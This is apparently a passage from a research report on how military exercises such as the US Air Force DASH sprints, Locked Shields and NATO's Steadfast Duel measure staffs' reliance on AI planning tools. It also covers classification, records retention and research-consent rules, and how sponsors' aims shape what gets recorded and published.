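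An exercise would need fewer teams if every team planned twice, once with AI and once without, with half of the teams starting with AI. Each team would serve as its own comparison. If the teams' scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.7, about seven teams would be enough. This design needs two scenarios of similar difficulty, and teams that start with AI may carry ideas from it into the second round.

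The third team in Norway differed from the first in both its method and its use of AI, so either difference could have led to a better plan. A fourth team, using the design method without AI, would have helped to separate the two effects.

Researchers can recruit enough individuals for a comparison much more easily than enough staffs. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to answer realistic military intelligence questions with or without an AI tool, using the same 50 media articles. Random assignment makes it unlikely that all the good analysts end up in one group. But the study took place outside an exercise and tested individuals rather than a staff.

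The Norwegian experiment did not disrupt the exercise. That may be its most valuable result, because the universities could repeat it with each new class. Five years would give them five teams per method. They would have to use the same tool throughout, because otherwise changes in the AI between 2025 and 2029 could affect the results.

### The first Air Force sprint

The US Air Force has published more figures than are available from the Norwegian experiment. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, are two-week events in Las Vegas. Software developers watch air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then write a tool for one of the managers' decisions. The events use unclassified data, so companies can bring new software without waiting months for security approval.

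The sprints follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* quotes Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, as saying, "We're not professional scientists, but we're trying to exercise the scientific method". This division suits measurement because a crew can make the same kind of decision many times in an hour. It also removes much of what makes a headquarters difficult to study, such as a paragraph that four people handle before anyone signs it.

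For DASH-1, in April 2025, four companies and one military team wrote software to help battle managers decide what actions are possible against a target. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives initial results in which average decision time fell sevenfold and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said that the software's errors were "on par with human error". Henley wrote most of the official accounts of these events and works in public affairs for the host squadron's parent wing.

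Since the battle managers were compared with themselves, the result doesn't depend on one team being better than another. But they always used the software second, after they had practised. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the same order. The Air Force couldn't reverse it, because the tools didn't exist when the sprint began, but it could have added a final run without them to estimate the effect of practice. For example, a decision that took 14 minutes in the first run and 2 minutes with the software would be a sevenfold improvement. If it took 7 minutes in a final run without the software, practice would explain a doubling of speed and the software only the remaining factor of 3.5.

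The error figure is weak in a different way because it only compares the software's answers with people's answers. Cannon did not say how many of the software's errors the battle managers accepted, so the figure doesn't show how well crews caught them.

### Two accounts of DASH-2

In a July 2025 sprint, six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target. The official account is the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That September, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads the sprints, described the event to reporters at a conference.

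| | Official account | Major General Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Recommendations in less than 10 seconds | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people |
| Quantity | 30 times as many options as people alone | 10 plans, against 3 for people |
| Quality | Accuracy on par with people | Not all of the AI's plans were viable |
| Faults | One fix would have raised a tool's valid recommendations from 70% to over 90% | Subtle omissions, such as the effect of weather on a sensor |

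The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's measured tone with the enthusiasm of an Air Force press release issued days earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because a tool that was right 70% of the time would be on par with people if they also got 30% of their plans wrong. Claude didn't give an error rate for people, and the press release doesn't define "on par" in numbers.

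A tool with the same error rate as a human crew can still leave a staff with much more to check, because it produces more plans. At a 30% error rate, a crew that writes three plans will have about one bad plan, while a tool that writes ten will have about three. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% of those were bad, the crew would have received more than 1,800 bad solutions from each tool.

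Nobody would read 6,000 solutions arriving at more than one a second. The tools ranked their recommendations, so the battle managers would mostly see the top of the list. The most useful figure for them would be how often the first few recommendations were valid. If a tool is right 70% of the time overall, its top recommendation could nearly always be right, or it could rank its worst recommendations highest.

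The speed figures also need care because sources differ on the size of the gain. A drop from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold improvement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also counted the plans produced and reported a 400-fold improvement. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). His figure might include the time people took to read the options and choose one, which would make it the most relevant to a real headquarters, but he didn't say how his team had calculated it.

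DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of the event. Developers often sat next to the battle managers during the 45-minute test runs, and some worked through the simulation themselves while airmen instructed them. This arrangement is good for improving software quickly but poor for testing whether people can use it alone, because a battle manager who sees an odd recommendation can ask the person who wrote the code. One airman said the process took about 10 minutes in the baseline run, rather than Claude's 16, so the human baseline may have varied considerably between crews or tasks.

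Claude's example of a bad plan was one that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather. A battle manager who checked the weather report could catch that mistake, but Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than absurd ones. The Air Force's human performance researchers collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. Those data might show whether anyone caught such mistakes, but the official account contains only the general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people remain central to making them.

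### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In the third sprint, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write complete courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy vessel. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one scored 97%. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* also quotes Ohlund as saying his team "didn't observe hallucinations".

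Ohlund later gave the most important caveats to a reporter for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the people had trained for air operations, but the Air Force deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, with one hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force also deliberately put the crews under stress, which did not affect the software.

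The crews normally work on classified networks with real performance data. Here they had an unclassified approximation, so they couldn't rely on figures they knew by heart. They received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets listing each weapon's and jammer's probability of defeating a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure.

The software received the same documents, but the company behind the 97% score had first "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its algorithm could use. The score therefore reflects both the tool and its developers' preparation. A staff that received a new order overnight might not have anyone to do that work, or time to wait for it.

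Ohlund acknowledged all this and said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Because of his caveats, 48% is a poor estimate of how well battle managers plan in their normal jobs. The experiment still has some value, because a real war would also confront crews with unfamiliar problems. It is reasonable to conclude that a well-prepared tool can help people who are struggling with such problems.

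Weather is another reason for caution. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so people added its effects by announcing closed airfields or delays. Claude's example from DASH-2 was a tool that ignored cloud. Henley's account doesn't say whether the third sprint tested for that mistake again. If it didn't, the 97% may partly reflect an easier test.

Both accounts also omit how many plans the judges scored and whether the judges knew which ones came from AI. Two decades earlier, the CADET researchers had disguised their plans to keep such knowledge from biasing the judges.

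### The best of seven tools

The Air Force compared the best tool with human crews in general. Seven teams wrote software for DASH-3, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the average score of all seven tools or the score of the best crew.

Picking the best of several results gives an inflated score even when all the tools are equally good. Suppose that seven tools each produce a valid plan 75% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. Some tools will score higher than others by luck, and the best of the seven will score about 87% on average. If that tool then faced 20 new problems, its expected score would be 75%.

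Luck of this kind can't explain the whole gap in DASH-3. If all seven tools had a true success rate equal to the human level of 48%, the best score among them would have averaged only about 63% with 20 plans each. The winning tool was very probably better than the crews on these problems. The size of its lead is less certain, and the result shouldn't be taken as a measure of AI in general, because the other six tools may have done much worse.

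Choosing the best software is reasonable if the aim is to decide which to develop further. The Air Force could then test the winner on new problems, with a briefing package that its developers haven't seen. For a fair comparison between people and software, it could publish the average and the range for both. The range for people would be particularly interesting, since a crew with an experienced electronic warfare officer might have scored far above 48%.

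### Would the crew catch a bad plan?

Even a perfect measurement of the plans would not show how a crew relies on the tool. If 97% of the tool's plans are valid, a researcher can learn whether the crew catches bad plans only from the other 3%, and would need to watch about 670 plans to see 20 bad ones.

Battle managers in DASH-3 produced valid plans less than half the time, largely because they didn't know enough about the problems. The same gaps would make it harder to spot faults in somebody else's plan. An airman who has never worked with jammers, for example, may not recognise a bad jamming plan. People might therefore be least able to check the software on the problems where they need it most. This isn't certain, because finding a fault is often easier than writing a plan, but an experiment could test it.

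Planted errors would work here too. Exercise control could mix faulty plans, such as one that sends an infrared weapon into cloud, with the tool's good ones and count how many of each the crew rejects. Defense One (2026) describes closely related research with West Point cadets on whether the pressure of battle makes people more inclined to trust faulty outputs from a decision-support system. None of the public accounts of the three sprints describes a test of that kind.

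Instead, they mostly discuss trust. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager at DASH-3, said she had arrived sceptical but came to see the tools as a good starting point. She called some outputs "about 80% solutions". Her trust seems reasonable if she then found and fixed the other 20%. The quotation alone doesn't show whether she did, and Henley reports growing trust as a success in itself.

The Air Force has since made its tests more complex. In May 2026, its MASH event linked three tools so that one suggested actions, the next chose weapons and the last built a full plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the analysis was still under way but early trends again showed much faster decisions. Checking matters more when tools are linked. If each of the three were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three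 would be right only about 73% of the time, unless someone caught mistakes along the way.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that operators acted as expert evaluators and looked for flaws in the software's logic, while the developers sat directly behind them. Checking the output was the operators' task, so the fact that they did it is weak evidence of what they would do in a headquarters where their task was to win a battle. The plans improved markedly in the second week, but by then the tools had been in use for a week and the people had had a week of practice.

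MASH ran every company's software behind the same screen, so operators had the same experience whichever tool was in use. This would suit a study of reliance very well, because researchers could switch to a tool with known faults without telling the crew and see how long they took to notice.

Another sprint followed in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that measured baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools in real time, so that everyone could see the effect immediately. The account gives no figures for speed, accuracy or reliance, which makes it hard to compare the newer models with those of 2025.

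### Seventeen teams at Locked Shields

At Locked Shields, a large annual NATO cyber defence exercise, many teams do the same task, so a comparison doesn't depend on one team per method. In 2025, 17 national or multinational teams each had to protect a fictional country's military systems and infrastructure, working from the same scenario and order. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi and Moilanen) compares those teams' plans with plans written by AI agents.

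The teams' actual plans were not available, so the researchers used after-action reports to reconstruct the main decisions about which systems to protect first and how to organise the people. This is a weakness because a team writes its report after it knows the outcome, and may describe the priorities it ended up with instead of those it planned.

The researchers built five AI agents, ranging from a simple prompt to a system with a document store and a wargaming tool. They ran each agent with OpenAI's GPT-5, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, all well behind the models of December 2026. They ran each of the 15 combinations three times and kept the most comprehensive and coherent answer.

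Three experts who had led national teams at Locked Shields then scored the 15 plans. The best agent got 7 out of 10. With GPT-5, it also got full marks for its choice of what to defend. All the other agents either included systems that didn't exist or left out some they were supposed to protect. The most elaborate agent did worse than the one before it because the wargaming step made it focus on technical details, some of them made up, and it lost track of the full list of systems.

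The agents were poor at judging how many people they needed. On average they proposed teams 85% smaller than the real ones, or 15 people where a typical team had 100. The real teams are not ground truth, since those that performed best were 23% smaller than average. Sarjakivi and Moilanen point out that the size of national teams may also depend on budgets and on which specialists are available. But an 85% gap is far too large for these factors to explain, and the researchers suggest that the models had learned from older exercises, when teams were much smaller.

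Sarjakivi and Moilanen's study supports the claim that an agent can write a plan which experts consider fairly good. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion, that AI agents can significantly speed up planning, because no team planned with an agent's help. The experts also didn't score the human plans, so nobody knows whether 7 out of 10 is better or worse than a typical team would get. Keeping the best of three answers inflated the agents' results, just as choosing the best of seven tools inflated the results in Las Vegas. The researchers found large differences between runs, so a staff that asked only once might have received one of the discarded answers.

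That selection was a human check, since somebody read three plans and rejected two, which is close to what a good staff officer would do. Locked Shields has 17 teams working on the same problem, so it could support a proper study of whether an agent helps. Organisers could give an agent to a randomly chosen half of the teams and compare the two groups' results in the exercise. Eight or nine teams in each group would be enough to detect only a large benefit, but that is still much better than one team in each.

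### The same scenario for five days

The laboratory that hosts the sprints also runs larger experiments with tools closer to operational use. In June 2025 it held Experiment 3, in which an AI application in the Maven Smart System made recommendations to targeting teams. AFCEA's *Air Force Experiments With AI To Advance the Kill Chain* reports that the teams also made their own courses of action without the tool so that observers could compare the two. This comes closer to a test of reliance than any of the sprints, but the experiment apparently stopped at the comparison. If people write down their own answer before seeing the AI's and then make a final choice, the change between their first and final answers directly measures the AI's influence.

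Capstone 2025 ended that year's series on 17–21 November at Nellis Air Force Base. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* lists participants from four US services and several allies. They used Maven and other Palantir software, including Maverick, which recommends weapons for targets. In the replanning part, operators generated more than 300 solutions.

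The designers kept the scenario, targets and air orders the same every day while making conditions harder with more threats, bad weather and closed air bases. This gave them a constant baseline for finding trends. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that operators noticed discrepancies in Maverick's recommendations early in the week and changed its settings to set its priorities. Its recommendations then became more accurate.

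This is one of the few public reports from these events of people noticing that an AI recommendation was wrong. But like the 101st Airborne captains' list of errors, it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

The improvement is also difficult to interpret. Over the five days, the operators gained practice, the conditions became harder and the settings changed, so a trend could have several causes. The operators also adjusted Maverick on the same targets they then used to judge it. If they knew by Thursday which weapon they wanted for a particular target, they could have kept changing the settings until Maverick recommended it. Testing it on new targets on the last day would have shown whether it had improved.

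British participants ran their own AI planning tool, Air Power 4.0, alongside the American systems. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, the squadron's commander, called the direct comparison "unparalleled", but Henley doesn't report which did better. According to Finney in SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor*, the detailed analysis of Maven is in an after-action report that the Air Force has not released.

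The table below counts reliance as measured only if a public account gives figures for what people did with right and wrong AI outputs.

| Comparison | Design | Sample | Main measure | Reliance measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADET at Fort Leavenworth, about 2002 | One team with planning aids, one without | Two teams of eight officers | Time and quality of plans | No |
| CADET blinded test, about 2002 | Judges graded disguised human and computer plans | Five scenarios, nine judges | Quality grades | No, though users were seen to check less with experience |
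| Comprehensive Shield, June 2025 | Three methods, two of them with AI | One team per method | Participants' experience of planning | No, only that one team used the tool less |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Same crews without software, then with it | US and Canadian battle managers, five software teams | Speed, number of valid solutions, errors | No |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Work without software compared with work using it | Battle managers, seven software teams | Speed, number and validity of options | No |
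| DASH-3, September 2025 | Crews' plans compared with those of the best tool | Crews from three countries, seven software teams | Speed and share of viable plans | No |
| Locked Shields 2025 | Agents' plans compared with decisions in after-action reports | 17 human teams, 15 AI plans, three experts | Expert scores and similarity to the teams' decisions | No, since no team used the agents |
| Capstone, November 2025 | Same scenario for five days, with rising difficulty | Operators from four US services and several allies | Trends in the tools' performance | No, though operators noticed some errors |

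## Secrecy, records rules and research consent

Some of the missing figures may already exist in reports that outsiders can't read, such as the Air Force's unreleased analysis of Maven at Capstone 2025. Secrecy rules govern who may see such a report, and records rules govern whether anyone keeps the prompts and drafts behind it. A researcher who wants to study the officers who wrote those prompts must also follow the rules that protect research participants.

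### Who may read what

Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, the United States classifies information at three levels, according to the damage its disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). NATO has similar levels and adds a lower one, NATO Restricted. A person may read a Secret document only if they have a clearance to that level and need to know the contents for their work. Networks have levels too, so a planner may not paste a Secret estimate into a chatbot approved only for unclassified work.

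Unclassified information can still be restricted. Controlled unclassified information is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect, such as personal data or a contractor's technical data. The Pentagon also puts distribution statements on technical documents. Statement A permits public release, Statement D limits a document to the Defense Department and its contractors, and Statement E limits it to the department alone. A technical report on an unclassified chatbot could carry Statement E, in which case a university researcher would not normally see it.

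The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. That should help a researcher who wants to publish how often a staff failed to notice a wrong fuel site. In practice the rule is hard to apply, because a weakness that embarrasses a commander may also be useful to an enemy.

### How harmless prompts add up to a secret

Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items, such as a prompt log, if the items together reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. In this invented extract, four sections of one headquarters use the same chatbot on a Tuesday night.

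| Time | Section | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:10 | Logistics | How long does it take to refuel 40 tanks? |
| 01:25 | Engineers | How strong a current can a floating bridge withstand? |
| 01:40 | Intelligence | What time is first light on Thursday? |
| 02:05 | Fires | How long does smoke last in a light wind? |

Any soldier might ask one of these questions, but someone who read them together could infer that tanks will cross a river on a floating bridge at first light on Thursday, under cover of smoke.

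Deleting the text of the prompts would help, but the logs would still show when each section used the AI. An enemy who saw a sudden burst of activity among the engineers might guess that a crossing was coming. Logs from several exercises would show how long the headquarters takes to plan and which section is usually late.

This creates a problem for anyone studying reliance. To follow the fuel paragraph from one desk to the next, analysts need to join logs from different tools by user and time, and joining them creates the compilation. A research team should ask the exercise's security officials for a ruling on the joined data set before the exercise starts, because a ruling that each prompt is unclassified would not be enough.

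### From a secret network to a journal

Suppose a university team studies a ten-day exercise on a NATO Secret network. At the end, the team has 400 coded episodes, the observers' remarks, and a log of prompts, drafts and edits. It wants to publish an article on how often the staff caught the AI's errors.

Observers need security clearances, which can take months to get. Some good researchers can't get one because of their nationality, and the team may have to replace them with serving officers or contractors, who know the work well but are less independent of the sponsor.

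A security clearance lets observers into the room but doesn't permit them to record. The host may allow handwritten notes but forbid audio recording and screen capture, as at one exercise Drury observed.

 

Next, someone has to move the data to a network with a lower classification. An authorised reviewer checks each file for secrets, including any hidden in comments and tracked changes, and might release only plain text or finished tables. The team would then lose the edit history, which showed who corrected the fuel site, from the released copy. The team would do better to finish its analysis on the Secret network and move only the results.

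Redaction removes places, units and times from the remaining text. If a report says the draft put the fuel point at "[deleted]" when it was at "[deleted]", readers can't judge whether the mistake was obvious. If the redactor also removes the tool's version, they can't tell whether the finding applies to the software in use today.

Officials then review the manuscript for release. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025), an instruction on the use of AI in public affairs, requires even the Pentagon's own press staff to verify that official information is appropriate to release. Release review delays a journal article and makes it harder to revise. If a referee asks for one more breakdown of the data, the researchers may need a second release review before they can answer.

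Allies must also agree to publication, because each nation controls how the information it supplied is used. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes how NATO's version of Maven enforces the limits nations set. If a nation marks an image "not for targeting", a tag keeps it out of the targeting workflow.

A refusal can remove a whole headquarters from the study and bias the result. In an invented exercise with 16 headquarters, the 12 that agree to publication leave an average of 20% of the AI's errors uncorrected, while the 4 that refuse leave 50%. The published average would be 20%, but the average across all 16 is 27.5%. Researchers should at least state how many headquarters they left out.

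### The Army's rule on keeping prompts

Researchers can study exercise data only if someone keeps it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that he had just signed a policy on AI, records and freedom of information. The official text is on the Army Publishing Directorate's website as PPM CIO-081.

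The U.S. Army memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) puts the main duty on system and application owners, who must capture and manage "input, output, iteration, interaction, feedback, and adaptation". This covers nearly everything a study of reliance would want, including rejected drafts as well as accepted ones.

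The text is less clear about how much owners must keep. One paragraph requires them to retain all user interactions as official records, but the next requires them to treat prompts and outputs as potential records, decide which ones qualify, and document their reasons. An owner who follows the second instruction could keep far less.

Federal guidance from August 2026 makes the narrower reading easier to defend. According to National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. What matters is whether the agency relied on the material, circulated it or used it for official business. Applied to the logistics officer's night shift, the guidance would probably work like this:

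| Material | Likely status | Consequence for a study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt saved in an Army system and used to write the order | Record | Available until its retention period ends |
| AI draft that the officer edited into the order | Record, but possibly an "intermediary" one | The Army may destroy it once the order exists |
| AI draft that the officer rejected | Probably not a record | Evidence of under-reliance can disappear |
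| Log that the system merely stores | Not a record for that reason alone | The Army may have no duty to keep it |
| Log that the Army captures for an investigation | Record | The Army must keep it for the required period |

An agency could follow this guidance and still delete the unedited and rejected drafts. Without them, nobody can measure what the staff changed or threw away. The National Archives leaves the decision on each kind of material mainly to the agency, so the Army can set stricter rules.

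Researchers can improve their chances by having the exercise plan state that the command will capture the log and use it for an official evaluation. The guidance's example of official use is an investigation, and an evaluation should qualify by the same reasoning. Naming a retention period would also be sensible, because records that an agency needs for less than 180 days can count as transitory.

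The U.S. Army memorandum also requires personnel to disclose prompts and outputs that qualify as government records when someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act still exempts classified information, material whose release would invade personal privacy, and many internal drafts and discussions that precede a decision. A staff's prompts could easily fall under all three of these exemptions.

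Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies generally don't have to do new research to answer a request, so asking the Army for its "AI error rate" would probably fail. A request for an existing monthly usage report on a named, unclassified tool is more likely to succeed. The act doesn't cover NATO, but it may cover a US agency's copy of a NATO document, subject to the same exemptions as other records.

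It's also unclear how well the software complies. Garciga told Breaking Defense that companies such as Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were each adding generative AI to their products "a little bit differently", and that the Army was working with them on contract terms. He expected to "miss some things". According to the September memo, the NGC2 prototype didn't log what users did, so it would have left little for the Army to keep or disclose.

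### When watching a staff counts as research

The US Common Rule on research with human subjects defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. This can include testing and evaluation. People become human subjects when a researcher studies information obtained by interacting with them or uses private information that identifies them.

Whether an observation counts as research depends on its purpose. A coach who notes that a section chief approved a draft without reading it, so that he can coach that chief, is not doing research, but a professor who records the same approval to estimate how often officers in general do this probably is. Similarly, a test of whether officers notice wrong coordinates from software is about people, while a test of whether the coordinates are correct is about the software.

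The rule excludes some operational activities that an agency authorises in support of defence missions. A command could use that exclusion to treat a study as part of its normal work, so someone other than the researcher or the sponsor's project manager should decide whether it applies.

Many surveys and observations qualify for lighter review if nobody can identify the participants, or if disclosure couldn't harm their careers. Leaving names off the coding sheet does little to hide identities, because a headquarters has only one chief of logistics and everybody knows who it is. A finding that this officer approved 30 drafts without reading them could affect the officer's promotion.

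Officers attend the exercise under orders, but they can decline to be research subjects. That is hard to do when a colonel has just welcomed the researchers and urged everyone to help. The Pentagon's instruction on human-subject research, DoDI 3216.02, bars superiors from influencing their subordinates' decisions and from being present when researchers recruit them or seek their consent. The researchers could ask each person privately and keep the answers from the chain of command.

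Even a few refusals to take part make it hard to follow a document through the staff. If a paragraph passes through four people and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the research team can follow only about 66% of paragraphs from start to finish. Officers who rarely check drafts may also be more likely to refuse, which would make the staff look more careful than it is.

Staff can't give fully informed consent if they don't know that researchers have planted errors to test them. Researchers could tell the staff beforehand that the exercise contains some false information, without saying where, and explain the details afterwards. This is fairer to the participants, but it may make them check information more than usual. An ethics board has to decide whether the researchers may withhold more than that.

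### What NATO has published about Steadfast Duel 2025

NATO staffs used AI in Steadfast Duel 2025, a very large command-post exercise that several NATO bodies wrote about. This makes it a good test of how much an outsider can learn.

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA, 2025) reports that about 7,000 people took part in the exercise from 22 to 29 October and that Maven was the "primary platform for warfighting integration". It credits Maven with faster data processing and "smarter decision support" but gives no figures for either. In August, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) hosted Maven training for more than 100 participants. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, called the coming exercise the first real test of the software for the alliance's operational command.

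NATO also experimented with a command-and-control system "enhanced by large language models". The Joint Warfare Centre's *Integration in Motion* (2025) adds that Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future forces and methods, sent a team of observers. It doesn't name the language models or report what the observers found.

The longest public account is an "exercise report" by Kucukaksoy and Lester (2025), *STEADFAST DUEL 2025*. They describe the exercise's scale, round-the-clock schedule and aims, and repeat the passage about language models almost word for word. They list seven distinguished visitors but don't say how many people used the AI or what for. Both work in communications, one as a public affairs officer and the other as a staff writer, so one would expect this kind of report from them.

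More detailed assessments probably exist. One staff member from NATO's space centre served on the evaluation team, according to NATO Space COE's *Steadfast Duel 2025* (2025). NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC, analysed lessons from this exercise and an earlier one in 2025 to give NATO's leaders an overview and its staffs more detail. Its public summary doesn't mention AI.

An outsider can tell from these accounts that Maven was widely available and that people trained on it, watched its use and submitted lessons afterwards. They can't tell how often staffs consulted it, what share of its outputs they checked, or whether a wrong output ever made it into an order.

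NATO's publications in 2026 contain more numbers, but mostly about the people who run exercises. Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that nearly 550 staff used Maven to deliver that exercise in May. These staff wrote storylines and moved the simulated enemy, so the figure excludes officers in the headquarters under training. David told SIGNAL Media that Maven had more than 10,000 users across NATO by the summer, but that figure doesn't separate one-time users from regular ones.

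The model is also hard to identify. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's operational headquarters, says the platform supports any AI model, such as Mistral's or Meta's. An outsider can't tell which one a particular staff used in October 2025. The software around the model changes quickly too. A data manager at the Joint Warfare Centre (2026) said the centre's developers can give users a working tool within days.

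Two public sources are more candid. The Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence's *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (2026) recommends setting data standards for Maven and piloting AI analysis tools on NATO Secret networks, which suggests that civil-military cooperation still lacked both. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (30 November 2026), David complains that officers of his rank prefer to "stick with the PowerPoint". His complaint is evidence that some officers avoid the tool, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

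NATO plans to measure some effects of AI. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) lists possible measures for the teams that design exercises, including the time they take to write events, their workload, and how much material they can reuse. Experts will also review the quality of the generated events. The list has no measure of how many bad events planners accept, although NATO could add one with little extra work, since the planners already save and edit the drafts.

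Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, said that assessing an exercise like Steadfast Deterrence takes 200 to 250 people and that AI could reduce this to 20 or 30 (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*). He also said that assessment still needs human judgement. If AI drafts the assessments, the smaller staff will also have to check those drafts.

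### What an enemy could use

NATO has good reasons to keep much of this secret. Von Butler told a training and simulation conference in London that the exercises are now based on real war plans, name Russia as the opponent and should focus on the alliance's weaknesses, as Magnuson reports. Prompts from such an exercise could reveal NATO's plans and the weaknesses that worry it.

Findings about reliance on AI could also help an enemy directly. If a study found that night shifts rarely check AI summaries of bridge conditions, an enemy who could plant false reports would know to plant them at night and make them about bridges. Officers may also be more honest about their mistakes if they are confident that an enemy won't read about them.

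This argument is much stronger for recent, specific findings than for old averages. An enemy would gain little from learning that a dozen unnamed staffs missed a quarter of planted errors with a model that NATO has since replaced. But other headquarters would learn that the problem is real and roughly how large. Secrecy can also give staffs a false sense of safety, because those that never see each other's error rates may assume that their own are normal.

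### Ways to publish safely

Governments already publish some usage totals without releasing the content. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon users of Maven used 20 billion tokens a day during the 2026 air war against Iran. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, each a little shorter than a word on average. Divided among 100,000 users, that would be 200,000 tokens each, or about ten hours of reading every day. People can't have read most of it, so the figure measures how much text the software processed and is almost no evidence of how much users relied on it.

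Error rates would be more useful. A command could publish that its staffs left 41 of 150 planted errors uncorrected, without describing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the errors were hard to spot, so the researchers could also give the same material to a few rested officers with unlimited time and publish how many errors they found. The researchers should also pool results from several headquarters, since a rate for the only corps in an exercise identifies the corps. Readers would still have to trust the coding, unless a second cleared team recoded a sample and published how often the two teams agreed.

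A command could instead release more detail after it has replaced the tool. The information would then be less dangerous, but also less useful. With a two-year delay, the first detailed results from Steadfast Duel 2025 would appear in late 2027 and describe models that few people still used.

An unclassified twin scenario would let researchers publish the most, including every prompt and draft. Exercise control would write a second problem with an invented country but the same kinds of task, time limits and planted errors. This would take staff time, and officers might behave differently without the real data they know, a difficulty that the battle managers in DASH-3 faced with stand-in data. The tools on an unclassified network may also differ.

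Researchers could test the twin by giving the same officers both versions, with half starting on each, and publishing only the difference in error rates. If officers kept 30% of errors in the secret version and 28% in the twin, outsiders would have some reason to trust the twin's detailed results. The Joint Warfare Centre already uses Maven to draft storylines for its exercises. This could greatly reduce the work of writing a second scenario, though someone would need to check the draft.

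## How sponsors' aims shape what is recorded and published

Even where secrecy rules allow publication, a result can be published only if someone recorded it and wants to release it. This depends largely on the exercise's sponsor.

Suppose a command pays for an exercise to find out whether an AI drafting tool speeds up planning. Its orders have been slow, so its planners measure the hours between receiving one order and signing the next. The tool's developers do most of the observing because they are already in the room. The report's author writes that planning time fell by 40% but doesn't mention that a paragraph on fuel named the wrong site, because the error seems isolated. The command then publishes a news story about the 40% reduction and files the report on a restricted network.

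The sponsor influenced the findings here by choosing the question, the measures, the observers, and what to report and release. Each choice is defensible and nobody lied, but the public has not learned whether the staff checked the drafts.

### Selection and suppression

Suppression means knowing of a finding and acting to keep it from people who would otherwise see it. Selection is the ordinary process of deciding what is worth asking, counting and publishing. Either can leave the same gap in the public record, so an investigator needs documents from before publication to tell which occurred.

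| Point of influence | Ordinary selection | Deliberate suppression | Evidence to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The sponsor asks about speed because its orders are late | The sponsor drops a question about errors after a trial run shows many | Dated drafts of the exercise plan |
| Measures | Planners count orders per day because the software does it for them | Someone replaces an error count once the errors are known | Earlier versions of the data collection plan |
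| Observers | Developers watch because they are already there | The sponsor shuts out an evaluator who wrote a critical report | Invitations, refusals and the reasons given |
| Report | An editor cuts one incident for length | A superior orders a known finding out | Drafts, comments and emails about them |
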